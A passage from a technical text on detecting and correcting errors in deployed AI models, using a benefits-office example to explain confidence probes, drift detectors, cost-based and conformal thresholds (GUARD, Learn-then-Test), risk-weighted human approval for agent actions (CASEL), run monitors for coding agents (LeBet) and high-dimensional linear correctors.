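Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, trigger a correction when a probe detects a confident error. A language model solves a maths problem, writes its answer, and then states whether it is confident, yes or no. Just before the model says yes or no, the probe estimates whether the answer is a confident error. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the method rescales some of the model's later attention outputs, which pushes the statement towards "no".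 The method doesn't change the answer, so another component still has to correct or withhold it.

| Model and setting | Confident errors changed to "no" | Right, confident answers changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, last token before the statement | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, five earlier tokens together | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma3-4B, last token before the statement | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma3-4B, five earlier tokens together | 9.5% | 0.7% |

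The paper's abstract mentions the 82.2% and the 5.1% in one sentence, but they come from different settings. The better Qwen setting for a trigger depends on the error rate. Suppose every "no" went to the corrector from the 10,000-decision example. With 5% of decisions wrong, the 82.2% setting would leave 233 errors and the 63.3% setting 264. With 2% wrong, the 82.2% setting would leave 158 and the 63.3% setting 136. The method has so far worked only on maths problems with a yes-or-no confidence field, so rates on benefits applications could be quite different.

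### Outside evidence

A failed software test, a rejected bank transfer or an appeal can reveal an error without relying on the model's assessment of its own answer. If a language model writes a program, the system can run tests on it before anyone uses it. These tests take work to write and run, and they miss errors in the parts of the program they don't cover.

Complaints arrive later and cover errors unevenly. The cleaner has a reason to appeal against her refusal, but an applicant who receives too much money has little reason to report it. Some people will also appeal against correct refusals, and staff have to examine those cases too. Once staff have established the right answer, they can use each complaint as a labelled example to train an error predictor, but a predictor trained only on complaints will learn little about overpayments.

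### Drift detectors

A drift detector watches the stream of cases and raises an alarm when its statistics change, for example because a large employer has redesigned its payslips. The Page–Hinkley test adds up deviations from the normal level. In a simple version, it starts from g_0 = 0 and updates

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + x_t − μ − δ)

with an alarm when g_t exceeds λ. Here x_t is the latest measurement, μ the normal level, δ a tolerance and λ the alarm level. Suppose caseworkers check a sample of decisions every day. The normal error rate is 5%, δ is 1 percentage point and λ is 10 points. If the error rate rises to 8%, the sum grows by about 2 points a day and passes 10 on the sixth day. A rise to 5.5% would stay within the tolerance, apart from random variation. A second sum with the signs reversed detects a fall, which could mean that the error rate has dropped below the corrector's break-even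 rate.

Published results for these detectors conflict. In *What Changed?* (2026), Page–Hinkley had a false-alarm rate of 13% at its default settings. DDM, which compares the current error rate with its lowest level so far, had a rate of 65%. Both missed 5% of the changes. When tuned to raise no false alarms, Page–Hinkley missed every change in one standard family of data streams. But that paper promotes its own detector, and *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts DDM among the detectors that limit false alarms well. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which forecasts the load on cloud computers, DDM never fired in four scenarios with real drift, while Page–Hinkley fired once in each. DDM probably did poorly there because it was made for right-or-wrong outcomes and the forecasts had continuous errors. An office should test a detector on its own past data, including periods when it knows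 something changed.

Monitoring errors requires labels that arrive soon after each decision. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that when labels arrive late, detectors have to monitor the inputs or the predictions instead. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by measuring the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of old and new values. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), it detected drift on up to 90% of the affected days with few false alarms, while another label-free test, MMD, detected almost none at its default settings. Label-free tests can't show whether a change in the inputs has caused more errors, and they miss a change in the rules that leaves the inputs looking the same.

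An alarm doesn't identify which letters are wrong, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that research on detection offers little guidance on what to do next. The response to an alarm can matter more than the choice of detector. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) replaced its own detector with Page–Hinkley, which took an average of 572 samples to detect one type of change, compared with 462 for the original. When the system kept its older data and regrouped it after an alarm, the two detectors gave nearly the same results. The benefits office might respond to an alarm by sending every application with the new payslip to a caseworker until a correction is ready.

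### Before, during or after the output

| When the trigger fires | Signals available | What the system can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the output | distance, rules about the input, drift alarms | send the case to another model or a person |
| During the output | token probabilities, probes | stop, or change the rest of the output |
| After the output, before any action | agreement, disagreement, rules about the output, tests | override, revise or withhold |
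| After the action | complaints, appeals, failed payments | repair the damage |

A trigger that fires before the model produces its output avoids computing that output, but it can only be based on how difficult the case looks. One that fires during the output can stop a long answer early, although much of the evidence may not be available yet. Gorbett and Jana found that, on school maths, scoring only the final answer's tokens worked almost as well as scoring the whole chain of reasoning.

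Waiting for the complete output provides more evidence but adds delay. A chat service can limit the delay by running a fast check on every output and a slower one only on the outputs that the fast check flags. A moving machine may have to act sooner, while it can still reach a safe state. The benefits office can wait an hour before it sends a letter, so it has time to check the finished decision against the payslip and have a second model read the doubtful cases.

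## Setting the threshold for intervening

The corrector acted on the cleaner's application because its score of 0.81 passed the threshold of 0.70. With a lower threshold, the corrector would act on more errors, but it would also act on more correct decisions and make some of them wrong. The best threshold depends on the benefit of fixing an error relative to the harm of introducing one.

### When a correction pays

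Consider one application on which the primary model's decision is wrong with probability p. If the decision is wrong, the corrector fixes it with probability f, and the fix brings a benefit B. If the decision is right, the corrector spoils it with probability s, which does harm H. (In the break-even formula for a whole trigger, f stood for the share of false triggers.) On average, correcting this application pays when

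p·f·B > (1 − p)·s·H

and solving for p gives the cut-off:

p > sH / (fB + sH)

When f is 0.9, s is 0.1 and B equals H, the cut-off is 0.1. Of 100 applications at the cut-off, 10 are wrong and 90 are right. The corrector fixes 9 of the wrong decisions and spoils 9 of the right ones. Above the cut-off it fixes more decisions than it spoils, so it should act even on a decision that is 85% likely to be right.

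| Situation | f | s | H compared with B | Cut-off for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.9 | 0.1 | equal | 10% |
| Corrector that rarely spoils anything | 0.9 | 0.01 | equal | 1% |
| Weak corrector | 0.5 | 0.3 | equal | 38% |
| Costly mistakes | 0.9 | 0.1 | five times as large | 36% |

In the benefits office, H depends on the direction of the change. An applicant who wrongly loses a payment may miss the rent, while the office can reclaim at least part of a payment it should not have made. The office therefore needs a higher cut-off for turning payments into refusals than for turning refusals into payments. If each correction also costs k to carry out, the numerator becomes sH + k.

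The rule works only if p is the actual probability that the decision is wrong. Among decisions with a trigger score of 0.70, 70% may be wrong, or only 15%, so the office has to check by counting errors among past cases with similar scores. It should also measure f and s on cases near the cut-off. Applications that are hard for the primary model may also be hard for the corrector, so an average over all cases can overstate how well the corrector performs there.

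### Abstaining and deferring

The same reasoning applies to abstention. If a caseworker always decides correctly, f is 1 and s is 0, and the cut-off falls to k/B, the cost of a review divided by the cost of the error it prevents. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper. If a review costs the office 5 and a wrong decision costs 100, the office should withhold every decision with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

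Caseworkers make mistakes as well. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel studied in 2018, assigns each case to the model or the caseworker, whichever is more likely to get it right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the system defers when the model's chance of error exceeds the caseworker's by more than a set margin, which is the burden of asking as a fraction of the harm from one error. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of applications with blurred payslips, but caseworkers are wrong on 25% of the same applications. Chow's rule would send these cases to a caseworker and make the results worse. On self-employed applicants, where the model errs in 12% of cases and caseworkers in 3%, deferring helps. To learn such a rule, the office needs past cases for which it knows both the caseworker's decision and the right answer.

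### A threshold from a harm budget

An office may be unable to say how much harm a wrongly refused payment does, and its estimates of p may be inaccurate. It can instead decide how often corrections may do harm and use labelled cases to set the threshold. Angelopoulos and co-authors published a method for this, conformal risk control, in 2024. GUARD, the corrector for frozen models with missing inputs, applies it as follows.

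1. Divide the labelled cases into separate sets. GUARD looks up similar cases in one set, fits the correction and the score on another, and keeps a third for the threshold alone. A fourth set serves for the final test.
2. Define harm. Pham Cong and colleagues count a correction as harmful if it raises the loss by more than 0.05. Under log loss, lowering the right answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.76 is enough, so a harmful correction need not change the decision.
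3. Score each candidate correction. GUARD uses a logistic regression that predicts whether the correction will lower the loss. Its five inputs are the frozen model's highest probability and entropy, the highest probability in the estimate from similar cases, the total difference between the two predictions, and a flag for whether they nearly agree.
4. Set a harm budget α, the largest acceptable chance that the system corrects the next case and harms it.
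5. Run the corrector on the n cases of the third set without acting on the results. For each possible threshold, count the harmful corrections k among cases that score above it, and choose the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 199 calibration cases and a budget of 5%, the condition becomes (k + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05, so k can be at most 9. The office sorts the cases from highest score to lowest and finds the tenth harmful correction. If that case scored 0.62, the threshold is 0.62 and the corrector acts only on higher scores. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, even k = 0 fails the condition, so the corrector never intervenes.

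The extra 1 stands for the next case, whose outcome is unknown. If the office knew the outcomes of all 200 cases, it could choose the lowest threshold that gives at most 10 harmful corrections. If the new case is equally likely to be any of the 200, its chance of being one of those harmful corrections is at most 5%. The office sees only 199 outcomes, so it treats the new case as harmful and allows at most 9 harmful corrections among the other 199. This threshold is never lower than the one it would choose if it knew all 200 outcomes, and raising the threshold never increases the number of harmful corrections.

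This argument holds only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they would be just as likely to occur in any other order. Independent draws from one unchanging population are exchangeable, but applications from before a change in the benefit rules are not exchangeable with those from after it. The office must also fix the corrector and the score before it looks at the calibration cases.

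The quality of the score doesn't affect the bound. A poor score makes the system miss useful corrections, and in the extreme case the system can only correct everything or nothing. When Pham Cong and colleagues used the agreement flag alone as the score, it had the same value for every case in two of their datasets. The method corrected nothing in one and everything in the other, and both results stayed within the budget.

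Raising the threshold after calibration preserves the bound. So if the trigger's score is a calibrated estimate of p, the office can compute one threshold from its costs and another from its harm budget, and use the higher one.

### What the budget leaves open

The bound limits the share of all cases that the system harms by correcting them. Under a 5% bound, a quarter of the corrections can be harmful if the system corrects 20% of cases, and all of them can be if it corrects fewer than 5%.

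A 5% budget also allows up to 500 harmful corrections among 10,000 applications a day, as many as the primary model's own errors. An office with a fairly accurate model needs a much smaller budget, and smaller budgets require more labels. With the same 199 cases, a 1% budget would allow only one harmful correction during calibration.

If any increase in loss beyond the tolerance counts as harm, some harm is unavoidable. Even the ideal correction from 0.9 to 0.7 in the earlier example would count as harmful in 70% of cases. For two-way decisions, Pham Cong and colleagues prove that among corrections large enough to do harm, the share that does so can't fall below the error rate of the best possible predictor on those cases.

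### What GUARD achieved

Pham Cong and colleagues tested GUARD on nine pairings of a frozen model with a dataset, across six fields, with a harm budget of 20%. They degraded real inputs, for example by removing leads from heart recordings or cutting protein sequences short. Average gains ranged from 1.0 to 19.0 points on each benchmark's own measure. The table compares GUARD with blanket correction, which applies the same corrector to every case. All gains in the table are measured in accuracy, so they differ slightly from the range above.

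| Task (dataset) | Blanket gain, points | Blanket harm | GUARD gain, points | GUARD harm | GUARD's corrections that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in video (CMU-MOSEI) | 6.7 | 33.1% | 5.1 | 10.6% | 32.2% |
| Emotion in conversation (IEMOCAP) | 1.0 | 31.5% | 0.8 | 8.6% | 29.1% |
| Activity from worn sensors (OPPORTUNITY) | 18.3 | 27.9% | 17.8 | 16.9% | 26.1% |
| Events in video with sound (AVE) | 8.4 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 17.8% | 29.2% |
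| Hand gestures from muscle signals (NinaPro) | 9.2 | 12.5% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 17.3% |
| Heart recordings (PTB-XL) | 17.0 | 23.9% | 16.5 | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| Drugs binding to proteins (three datasets) | 8.5 | 27.5% | 8.4 | 15.0% | 23.9% |

Blanket correction exceeded the 20% budget on six of the seven benchmarks, while GUARD stayed within it on all seven. The gate did not make the system more accurate, and on sentiment it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. An operator who cares only about the number of right answers could correct everything, but the gate is useful when changing a right answer to a wrong one does more harm than leaving a wrong answer uncorrected.

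Between 17% and 32% of the corrections that GUARD applied still raised the loss beyond the tolerance, though most of these did not turn a right decision into a wrong one. Across all cases, corrections made right decisions wrong in 1.3% to 6.4% and wrong decisions right in 3.0% to 23.8%. The balance was least favorable for emotion recognition, where corrections fixed 3.0% of decisions and spoiled 2.2%. For that task, the corrections would do more harm than good if the harm from spoiling a decision were more than about 1.4 times the benefit of fixing one.

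Harm is low partly because GUARD raises the threshold further after calibration, to drop corrections that seem to add little. This reduced harm by 1.8 to 9.6 percentage points and lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points, except on sentiment, where the gain fell from 6.4 to 5.1 points. Replacing the learned score with a random one under the same procedure kept harm close to the budget or below it, but reduced the gain on drug binding from 8.4 to 4.8 points.

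### Average and high-probability guarantees

Conformal risk control limits harm on average over all the calibration sets an office might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that does more harm than the budget allows. Learn-then-Test, another method by Angelopoulos and co-authors, gives a stronger guarantee. The threshold it selects has a true harm rate within the budget with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method tests thresholds one at a time, in an order fixed beforehand, to see whether the data rule out a harm rate above the budget. It stops at the first threshold that fails and uses one that passed.

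The extra certainty from Learn-then-Test requires a safety margin. With 199 calibration cases and a 5% limit on harmful corrections, an exact binomial test at the 5% level allows 4 harmful corrections, compared with 9 under conformal risk control. Learn-then-Test also needs a stronger assumption, normally that the calibration cases are independent draws from one population.

Pham Cong and colleagues ran GUARD and Learn-then-Test with the same corrector and score. Learn-then-Test did less harm on all seven benchmarks, and its accuracy was at most 0.4 points lower. The accuracy gap was wider when labels were scarce. With 40 labelled heart recordings, half of them used for calibration, GUARD gained 12.8 points with 12.5% harm, and Learn-then-Test gained 5.6 points with 4.5% harm. With the full set of labels, GUARD and Learn-then-Test gained 16.5 and 16.1 points respectively. An office that calibrates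 once and keeps the threshold for a year relies on a single calibration sample, so it has good reason to prefer Learn-then-Test if it can collect several hundred labels.

### Other conditions and subgroups

Neither guarantee holds once the cases change. Pham Cong and colleagues fitted the corrector, score and threshold under one pattern of missing inputs and used them under another. Harm reached 23% on sentiment, 22% on emotion and 52% on hand gestures. The worst result came from a corrector fitted to recordings with few electrodes and used on recordings with many, which lowered accuracy by 8.3 points. When the corrector was fitted to recordings with many electrodes and used on recordings with few, accuracy rose by 1.6 points and harm was 5.5%.

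When only the calibration cases used to set the threshold came from another condition, average harm stayed within the budget, although the guarantee no longer applied. The failures therefore came mainly from reusing the corrector and the score rather than the threshold.

A harm budget can be met across all cases together but exceeded for some groups of them. When different emotion recordings were missing different inputs, a single threshold without the extra tightening kept overall harm within 20%, but harm reached 29% for the worst pattern of missing inputs. Setting a separate threshold for each pattern brought that figure below 20%. The benefits office may likewise need separate thresholds for applicants with and without payslips, each with its own calibration cases. It also has to recalibrate as the applications change.

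### Agents with several possible interventions

An agent that acts through tools, for example by searching files or transferring money, makes many decisions whose stakes differ widely. A 20% chance of error is tolerable in a search and dangerous in a bank transfer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, extend the cost rule to such agents. For each proposed action, their system estimates the probability of failure p and the consequence of failure c, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then picks the intervention m with the lowest cost

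J(m) = γ_m·p·c + λ·k(m) + μ·q(m)

Here γ_m is the share of the risk that remains after the intervention, k is the computation the intervention uses, and q is the amount of people's time it takes. The weights λ and μ convert these amounts to the scale of the risk. The options in the main test were to execute the action directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment), or ask a person for approval. Sandboxing is available only for changes that the agent can undo, and approval only for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

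With λ at 0.02 and μ at 0.015, an irreversible transfer with p = 0.2 and c = 0.9 has a cost of 0.180 if executed directly, 0.096 with verification and 0.061 with approval, so the system asks a person for approval. A search with the same p and c = 0.05 has a direct cost of 0.010, which is below the cost of any check. The formula has no counterpart to s, on the assumption that a check never turns a right action into a wrong one. In practice, a verifier or a tired approver can block a correct action.

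All of CASEL's results come from simulation. Zhang and colleagues generated runs of 20 actions and assumed how often each action would fail and how well each intervention would work. For example, they assumed that verification leaves 42% of the risk and approval leaves 4%. The rules in the table had the same interventions available and used the same amount of computing.

| How the system chose which actions to check | Runs with a serious failed action | Actions sent for approval | Runs without any failed action |
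|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 14.8% | 6.9% | 48.8% |
| Consequence | 4.4% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Probability times consequence | 5.8% | 12.6% | 46.3% |
| CASEL's cost formula | 7.0% | 8.7% | 47.0% |

Taking consequences into account made the largest difference. Simple multiplication prevented slightly more serious failures than the cost formula, but the cost formula needed about 30% fewer approvals. When the interventions were half as effective as CASEL's estimate, its rate of serious failures tripled to 21.0%, still below the 24.3% of the rule based on probability alone. A cumulative risk budget for each run made the results worse with the same amount of computing. After a run exhausted its budget, the system used its checks on harmless late actions.

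CASEL also has an optional threshold with a guarantee, which Zhang and colleagues switched off for this comparison. With a chosen probability, it limits the average harm among actions that the agent executes directly. The bound is thus a rate among unchecked actions, whereas GUARD's bound is a share of all cases. A threshold passes if the average harm below it in the calibration data, plus a safety margin, stays under the limit ε:

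average harm + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n) ≤ ε

K is the number of thresholds tried, δ the accepted chance of failure and n the number of calibration actions below the threshold. Actions within a run depend on one another, so only one action from each run may be counted. With 20 thresholds and δ at 0.1, 199 calibration actions would give a margin of at least 0.115, which is too wide for most purposes. Zhang and colleagues used 40,000 simulated runs, which reduced the margin to about 0.010. At a limit of 0.014, the agent could execute 62% of actions directly, and the true average harm of those actions was 0.0035. The true harm never exceeded the limit in the simulation, but the margin made the rule far stricter than necessary.

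### Evidence that builds up during a run

A coding agent may work for hundreds of steps, and a single failed command says little about whether it will succeed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, present LeBet, a method that accumulates evidence over a run and stops the agent when the total passes a threshold. A monitor outputs X = 1 at each step that looks like part of a failing run and X = 0 otherwise. The evidence E starts at 1 and changes at step t by the rule

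E_t = E_(t−1) · e^(λX_t) / (1 − q + q·e^λ)

The reference level q lies between the shares of suspicious steps in successful and in failing runs, and λ (unrelated to CASEL's λ) sets how strongly each step counts. The system intervenes when the evidence E reaches 1/α. In the experiment q was 0.78, λ about 0.33 and α 0.01, so E had to reach 100. Each suspicious step multiplied E by 1.065 and each normal step by 0.768, so one normal step cancelled about four suspicious ones. A run would cross the threshold at step 73 if every step looked suspicious, but would need about 190 steps if 88% did, evenly spread.

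Chen and colleagues tested LeBet on real runs in which a coding agent built on the small language model Ministral 3 8B tried to fix 300 software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite collection. LeBet used 180 of the runs to learn a monitor made of seven readable rules, which it found by searching combinations of 5,356 simple conditions, such as repeated failed actions or too few edits. On the other 120 runs, stopping early saved 34% of the tokens. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed, but also 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded.

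The measured false-stop rate of 13.6% comes from only 22 successful runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. In the training runs, the rate was 2.9% (1 of 34 successful runs). Some of the difference may be chance, but searching through thousands of conditions can also produce one that fits quirks of those 34 runs.

LeBet's theorem bounds both false stops and missed failures for the next run, with a chosen probability over the training data. It needs no separate calibration set, but it requires exchangeability among the successful runs and among the failing ones. It also requires stability, which means that replacing some of the training runs would hardly change how the monitor rates a run. For a monitor fixed in advance, the bound on false stops is α plus the share of successful runs that may look more suspicious than the reference level. Chen and colleagues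 set that share at 10% during training, so with an α of 0.01 the bound would be 11%. The theorem adds further terms when the method learns the monitor from data.

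## Correcting known mistakes while the model stays unchanged

When a caseworker confirms that a decision was wrong, the benefits office knows one case where the model fails and what the right answer was. It can then add a component that recognises such cases and responds to them differently. Gorban, Tyukin and their co-authors do this with a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals. Language model researchers more often store each correction in a memory and check whether it applies to a new question. In both designs, the correction should apply to every case with the same mistake and no others.

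### Separating one error from everything else

In *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, the classifier takes a vector, a list of n numbers describing the system's state during one decision. The numbers can come from the input, the model's internal activations and its output. For the cleaner's application, they might be the figures on the form, 500 activations from a late layer and the probabilities of paying or refusing. Each decision is a point in n-dimensional space. The corrector needs a plane with the cleaner's case on one side and all the correct decisions on the other.

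On a sheet of paper covered with dots, a straight line can cut off a single dot only if that dot lies at the outer edge. In a space with many dimensions, nearly every point lies at the outer edge. Stochastic separation theorems put numbers on this effect. In the simplest one, the error and M correct decisions are independent random points, spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. For any ε between 0 and 1, a single plane separates the error from all M points with a probability of at least

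(1 − (1 − ε)^n) · (1 − ρ^n/2)^M, where ρ = √(1 − (1 − ε)²)

The first factor is the probability that the error lies within ε of the ball's surface. The plane is perpendicular to the line from the centre to the error, at a distance of 1 − ε from the centre, and cuts off a cap that contains the error. The cap fits inside half a ball of radius ρ, so it takes up at most ρ^n/2 of the unit ball's volume. The second factor is therefore a lower bound on the probability that none of the M correct decisions falls in the cap.

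When ε is 0.2, ρ is 0.6. In two dimensions, 36% of points lie in the shell, and the cap can hold up to 18% of the ball. In 50 dimensions, one point in 70,000 lies deeper than the shell, and the cap holds at most one part in 250 billion of the ball. A single plane therefore separates a random error from a billion correct decisions with a probability of about 99.6%.

The paper also checked two other distributions by simulation. The simulation drew 10,000 random points, computed a plane directly from each, and counted how many planes separated their point from all the others.

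| Dimensions | Points spread evenly in a cube | Normally distributed points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 27% | 16% |
| 20 | 95% | 77% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 98% |

Real decisions don't fill a ball or a cube evenly. In their 2018 paper on linear discriminants, Gorban and colleagues proved a version in which the existing decisions can lie anywhere in the ball. Only the new error has to be random, and its distribution must not be too concentrated, meaning that its density is nowhere more than C/r^n times that of an even spread, with r below 1. The separating plane is perpendicular to the line from the ball's centre to the error x, and α sets how far along that line the plane crosses it. If α is above 1/2 and r is above 1/(2α), the plane separates the error from any set of fewer than δ(2rα)^n/C points with a probability above 1 − δ.

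With α at 0.8, r at 0.9, C at 1 and δ at 1%, that allows about 90 existing decisions in 25 dimensions, 830,000 in 50 and 68 trillion in 100. Separating data that form tight clusters requires more dimensions. In 2021 Gorban and colleagues proved a similar theorem for clusters whose radius is a tenth of the whole ball's. With α at 0.9, one random cluster is separable from 30 others in 50 dimensions and from about 93,000 in 100.

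### Building the corrector

The classifier is usually a Fisher discriminant. It looks for the direction in which the errors lie far from the correct decisions, compared with how widely each group spreads:

w = (Σ_e + Σ_c)⁻¹ (μ_e − μ_c)

Here μ_e and μ_c are the average vectors of the errors and the correct decisions, and Σ_e and Σ_c are their covariance matrices. The score of a new case x is w·x, and the corrector acts when the score reaches a threshold c. Building the discriminant takes one calculation without repeated training, and most of the computation grows in proportion to the number of cases. The computation for a support vector machine, which searches for the plane with the widest margin, can grow with the cube of that number.

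*Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2018) gives the full procedure, which would work as follows in the benefits office.

1. Collect the state vectors of decisions that caseworkers have checked, and mark the errors.
2. Centre the data by subtracting the average vector from every case.
3. Drop the directions in which the cases hardly vary, because dividing by a tiny variance would magnify noise.
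4. Whiten the data, which means rescaling and rotating them until every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions correlate. An optional further step scales every vector to length 1.
5. Group the errors into clusters of similar vectors.
6. Build a Fisher discriminant for each cluster, with the threshold at the lowest score of any error in it. Discard discriminants whose threshold is too low, because their planes pass close to the centre of the data.
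7. Attach a response to each remaining discriminant, such as a different label, an alarm or a rejection.
8. Test the combined system on new cases and repeat the procedure if errors remain.

Clustering matters because one plane can't easily cut off errors that point in different directions. Suppose ten errors each lie at distance 1 from the centre, in directions at right angles to one another. If a plane perpendicular to their average direction is to cut off all ten, it can be at most about 0.32 from the centre, and many correct decisions may also lie beyond it. If the ten errors point in nearly the same direction, the plane can be close to distance 1 from the centre.

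If a plane still flags some correct decisions as errors, a second plane can separate them from the real errors. The corrector then acts only on decisions that fall on the error side of both planes. For a single error, a second plane at right angles to the first can exclude up to n − 1 wrongly flagged decisions, provided the points have no special alignment.

Correctors can also be added in a cascade, with each new corrector applied to the system as already corrected by the earlier ones. Removing an early corrector may therefore change what the later ones do.

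The 2021 design by Gorban and colleagues puts a dispatcher in front of a set of correctors instead. The dispatcher compares each decision with clusters of known errors and passes it to the corrector for the most similar cluster. That corrector checks whether the decision belongs with its errors and, if so, supplies a new answer. When someone reports a new error, the dispatcher updates its clusters and only the relevant corrector learns from it. In the office, one corrector might handle pay periods and another applicants with two employers. The dispatcher keeps the second corrector from accidentally acting on a pay-period case, but it can also send a case to the wrong corrector.

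### Pedestrians and sign language

The most detailed test used a neural network that detects pedestrians in video. *One-Trial Correction* trained the network on 114,000 image crops with a pedestrian and 375,000 without. The network classified all of these crops correctly, but on new images it still reported pedestrians where there were none. Each corrector read 4,096 activations from a late layer and could only cancel a detection.

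Whitening the data was essential. Without it, a corrector built to remove one false detection also rejected an average of about 2,400 (2.1%) of the 114,000 crops with real pedestrians. After the researchers reduced the data to 50 dimensions and whitened them, 25 separate Fisher correctors each removed their own false detection without rejecting any of the 114,000 crops. A single Fisher corrector for 25 errors at once failed with 50 dimensions but consistently worked with more than 87.

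The next tests used street video, where the correctors gradually lost true detections, as mentioned earlier. A recording from Nottingham contained 2,896 true detections and 189 false ones. A support vector machine removed 13 of the false detections before it lost any true ones. A Fisher corrector lost true detections faster, but it also removed more false ones than were used to build it. The paper gives the following results for support vector machines on two more videos.

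| Video | True detections, before and after | False detections, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA, 288 frames | 490 → 489 | 31 → 0 |
| Linthescher, 1,208 frames | 4,288 → 4,170 | 9 → 0 |

In the Linthescher video, the corrector cancelled 118 true detections to remove 9 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a false detection does at least 13 times as much harm as a missed pedestrian, and in a car the missed pedestrian probably does more harm. The researchers also trained a new corrector for each video, so the table shows that one plane can remove errors it was trained on but gives little evidence about errors in a new video.

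*Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles* tested correctors on an image network that recognised the ten digits of American Sign Language in 82.4% of 10,000 new pictures. The researchers built the correctors from 1,408 of the network's 1,760 errors and 6,592 of its correct answers, and kept the rest for testing. On the cases used for building, using more clusters removed more errors, and paired planes caused a negligible loss of correct answers. On the test cases, the improvement levelled off as the number of clusters grew, and the paired planes lost much of their advantage. The researchers interpret this as overfitting.

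The error vectors in that test were mostly at right angles to one another, apart from a few modest groups. *Blessing of dimensionality* explains why this is normal for random vectors. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is below 0.1 with at least 98.6% probability. This makes a known error easy to separate from everything else, but also means a corrector built for one error will seldom detect a different one. The separation theorems guarantee that a correction will do little damage to existing answers, but not that it will prevent the next mistake.

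### When real data lack the dimensions

A vector with thousands of numbers may vary in only a few directions. In the pedestrian test, two standard rules for choosing how many directions to keep gave 13 and 45 of the original 4,096. If the theorem for concentrated distributions applied with the same settings as before, it would allow one existing decision with 13 dimensions and about 130,000 with 45. The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on which rule is used, and the data don't determine that choice. Gorban and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a chemical toxicity test in which five dimensions were enough to replace an input of 522,242 numbers.

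Gorban and colleagues (2018) suggest measuring the effective dimension of the data. The office would take pairs of whitened decisions and count how often a plane built from one fails to exclude the other. If points fill an n-dimensional ball evenly and the plane passes through the chosen point, the average probability of failure is (1/2)^(n+1). A failure in about one pair in 2,000 would therefore suggest an effective dimension of 10, which is too low to rely on the theorems. The correctors might still work, but only a test on held-out cases could show it.

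The assumption that errors are independent is also weak. When an employer changes its payslips, the benefits model may make the same mistake on hundreds of applications in a week, so one error makes the next more likely. Some of the later theorems allow such dependence, provided each new case stays sufficiently unpredictable given the others. An office can hardly verify that condition because, as Gorban and colleagues acknowledge, people almost never know the probability distribution of data with many dimensions and rarely have enough observations to estimate it.

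### Error bounds without high dimension

In 2024, Tyukin and colleagues responded with correctors whose guarantees require neither many dimensions nor a known distribution. These correctors, described earlier, accept or reject a classifier's label. For each label, the method reduces the state vector to a single score, which is low for suspicious cases. It then sets the threshold so that a share Δ of known errors score at or below it.

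The method then needs only a bound on how far the distribution of sampled scores can differ from that of future scores. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives one that holds for any distribution. With n independent scores, the probability that the observed cumulative distribution differs from the true one by more than ε at any point is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The number of original dimensions doesn't appear in the bound because the method has already reduced each vector to one score.

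The office can calculate the bound on rejecting errors in advance, as in the earlier table. The bound on accepting correct answers has to wait for the data. If a is the share of known correct answers at or below the threshold and there are d of them, the method accepts a new correct answer with a probability of at least

1 − (a + ε + 2e^(−2dε²))

for whichever ε gives the highest value. With 1,000 correct answers, 10% of them below the threshold, the bound is about 84%.

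Both bounds apply to a new case from the same population as the labelled cases, which must be independent of one another. The 2024 method therefore removes the assumption about dimension but keeps much of the one about independence. It also requires labelled cases that were not used to train the classifier or choose the score. The guarantee covers only rejection, so someone still has to find the right answer.

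In the test, a network had to sort photographs of broken Roman pottery into five vessel forms. Without the correctors, it recognised 95% of one form but only 8% to 64% of the others, and it classified roughly 370 of 887 test images correctly (about 42%). With them, it answered 157 images and got 108 right (69%). The correctors withheld the other 730 images, which included around 90% of the network's errors but also some 260 images it had classified correctly. This might suit an archaeologist who can examine the rest by hand, but a benefits office would save little time if it had to send four out of five applications to caseworkers.

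| Label given by the network | Guaranteed limit on errors accepted | Errors accepted in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Form 1 | 19% | 12% |
| Form 2 | 43% | 31% |
| Form 3 | 39% | 58% |
| Form 4 | 9% | 4% |
| Form 5 | 46% | 73% |

Two labels exceeded their limits. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to small numbers, since the test contained only 12 errors for form 3 and 15 for form 5. That is plausible for form 3, because if the true rate were exactly 39%, seven or more accepted errors out of 12 would occur about 14% of the time. It is less plausible for form 5, where the corresponding figure is about 3%. Another possible cause is that the researchers used the same images to choose the scores and to set the thresholds, because labelled images were scarce. The theorem does not allow this reuse, so its guarantee did not strictly apply to the experiment.

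### A memory of corrections

Rejecting or relabeling an output is of limited use when the output is free text. If a language model gives applicants an outdated income limit, the correction is a sentence, and the system has to find every question it affects. Three designs from 2022 to 2024 established the main approach to storing such corrections outside the model.

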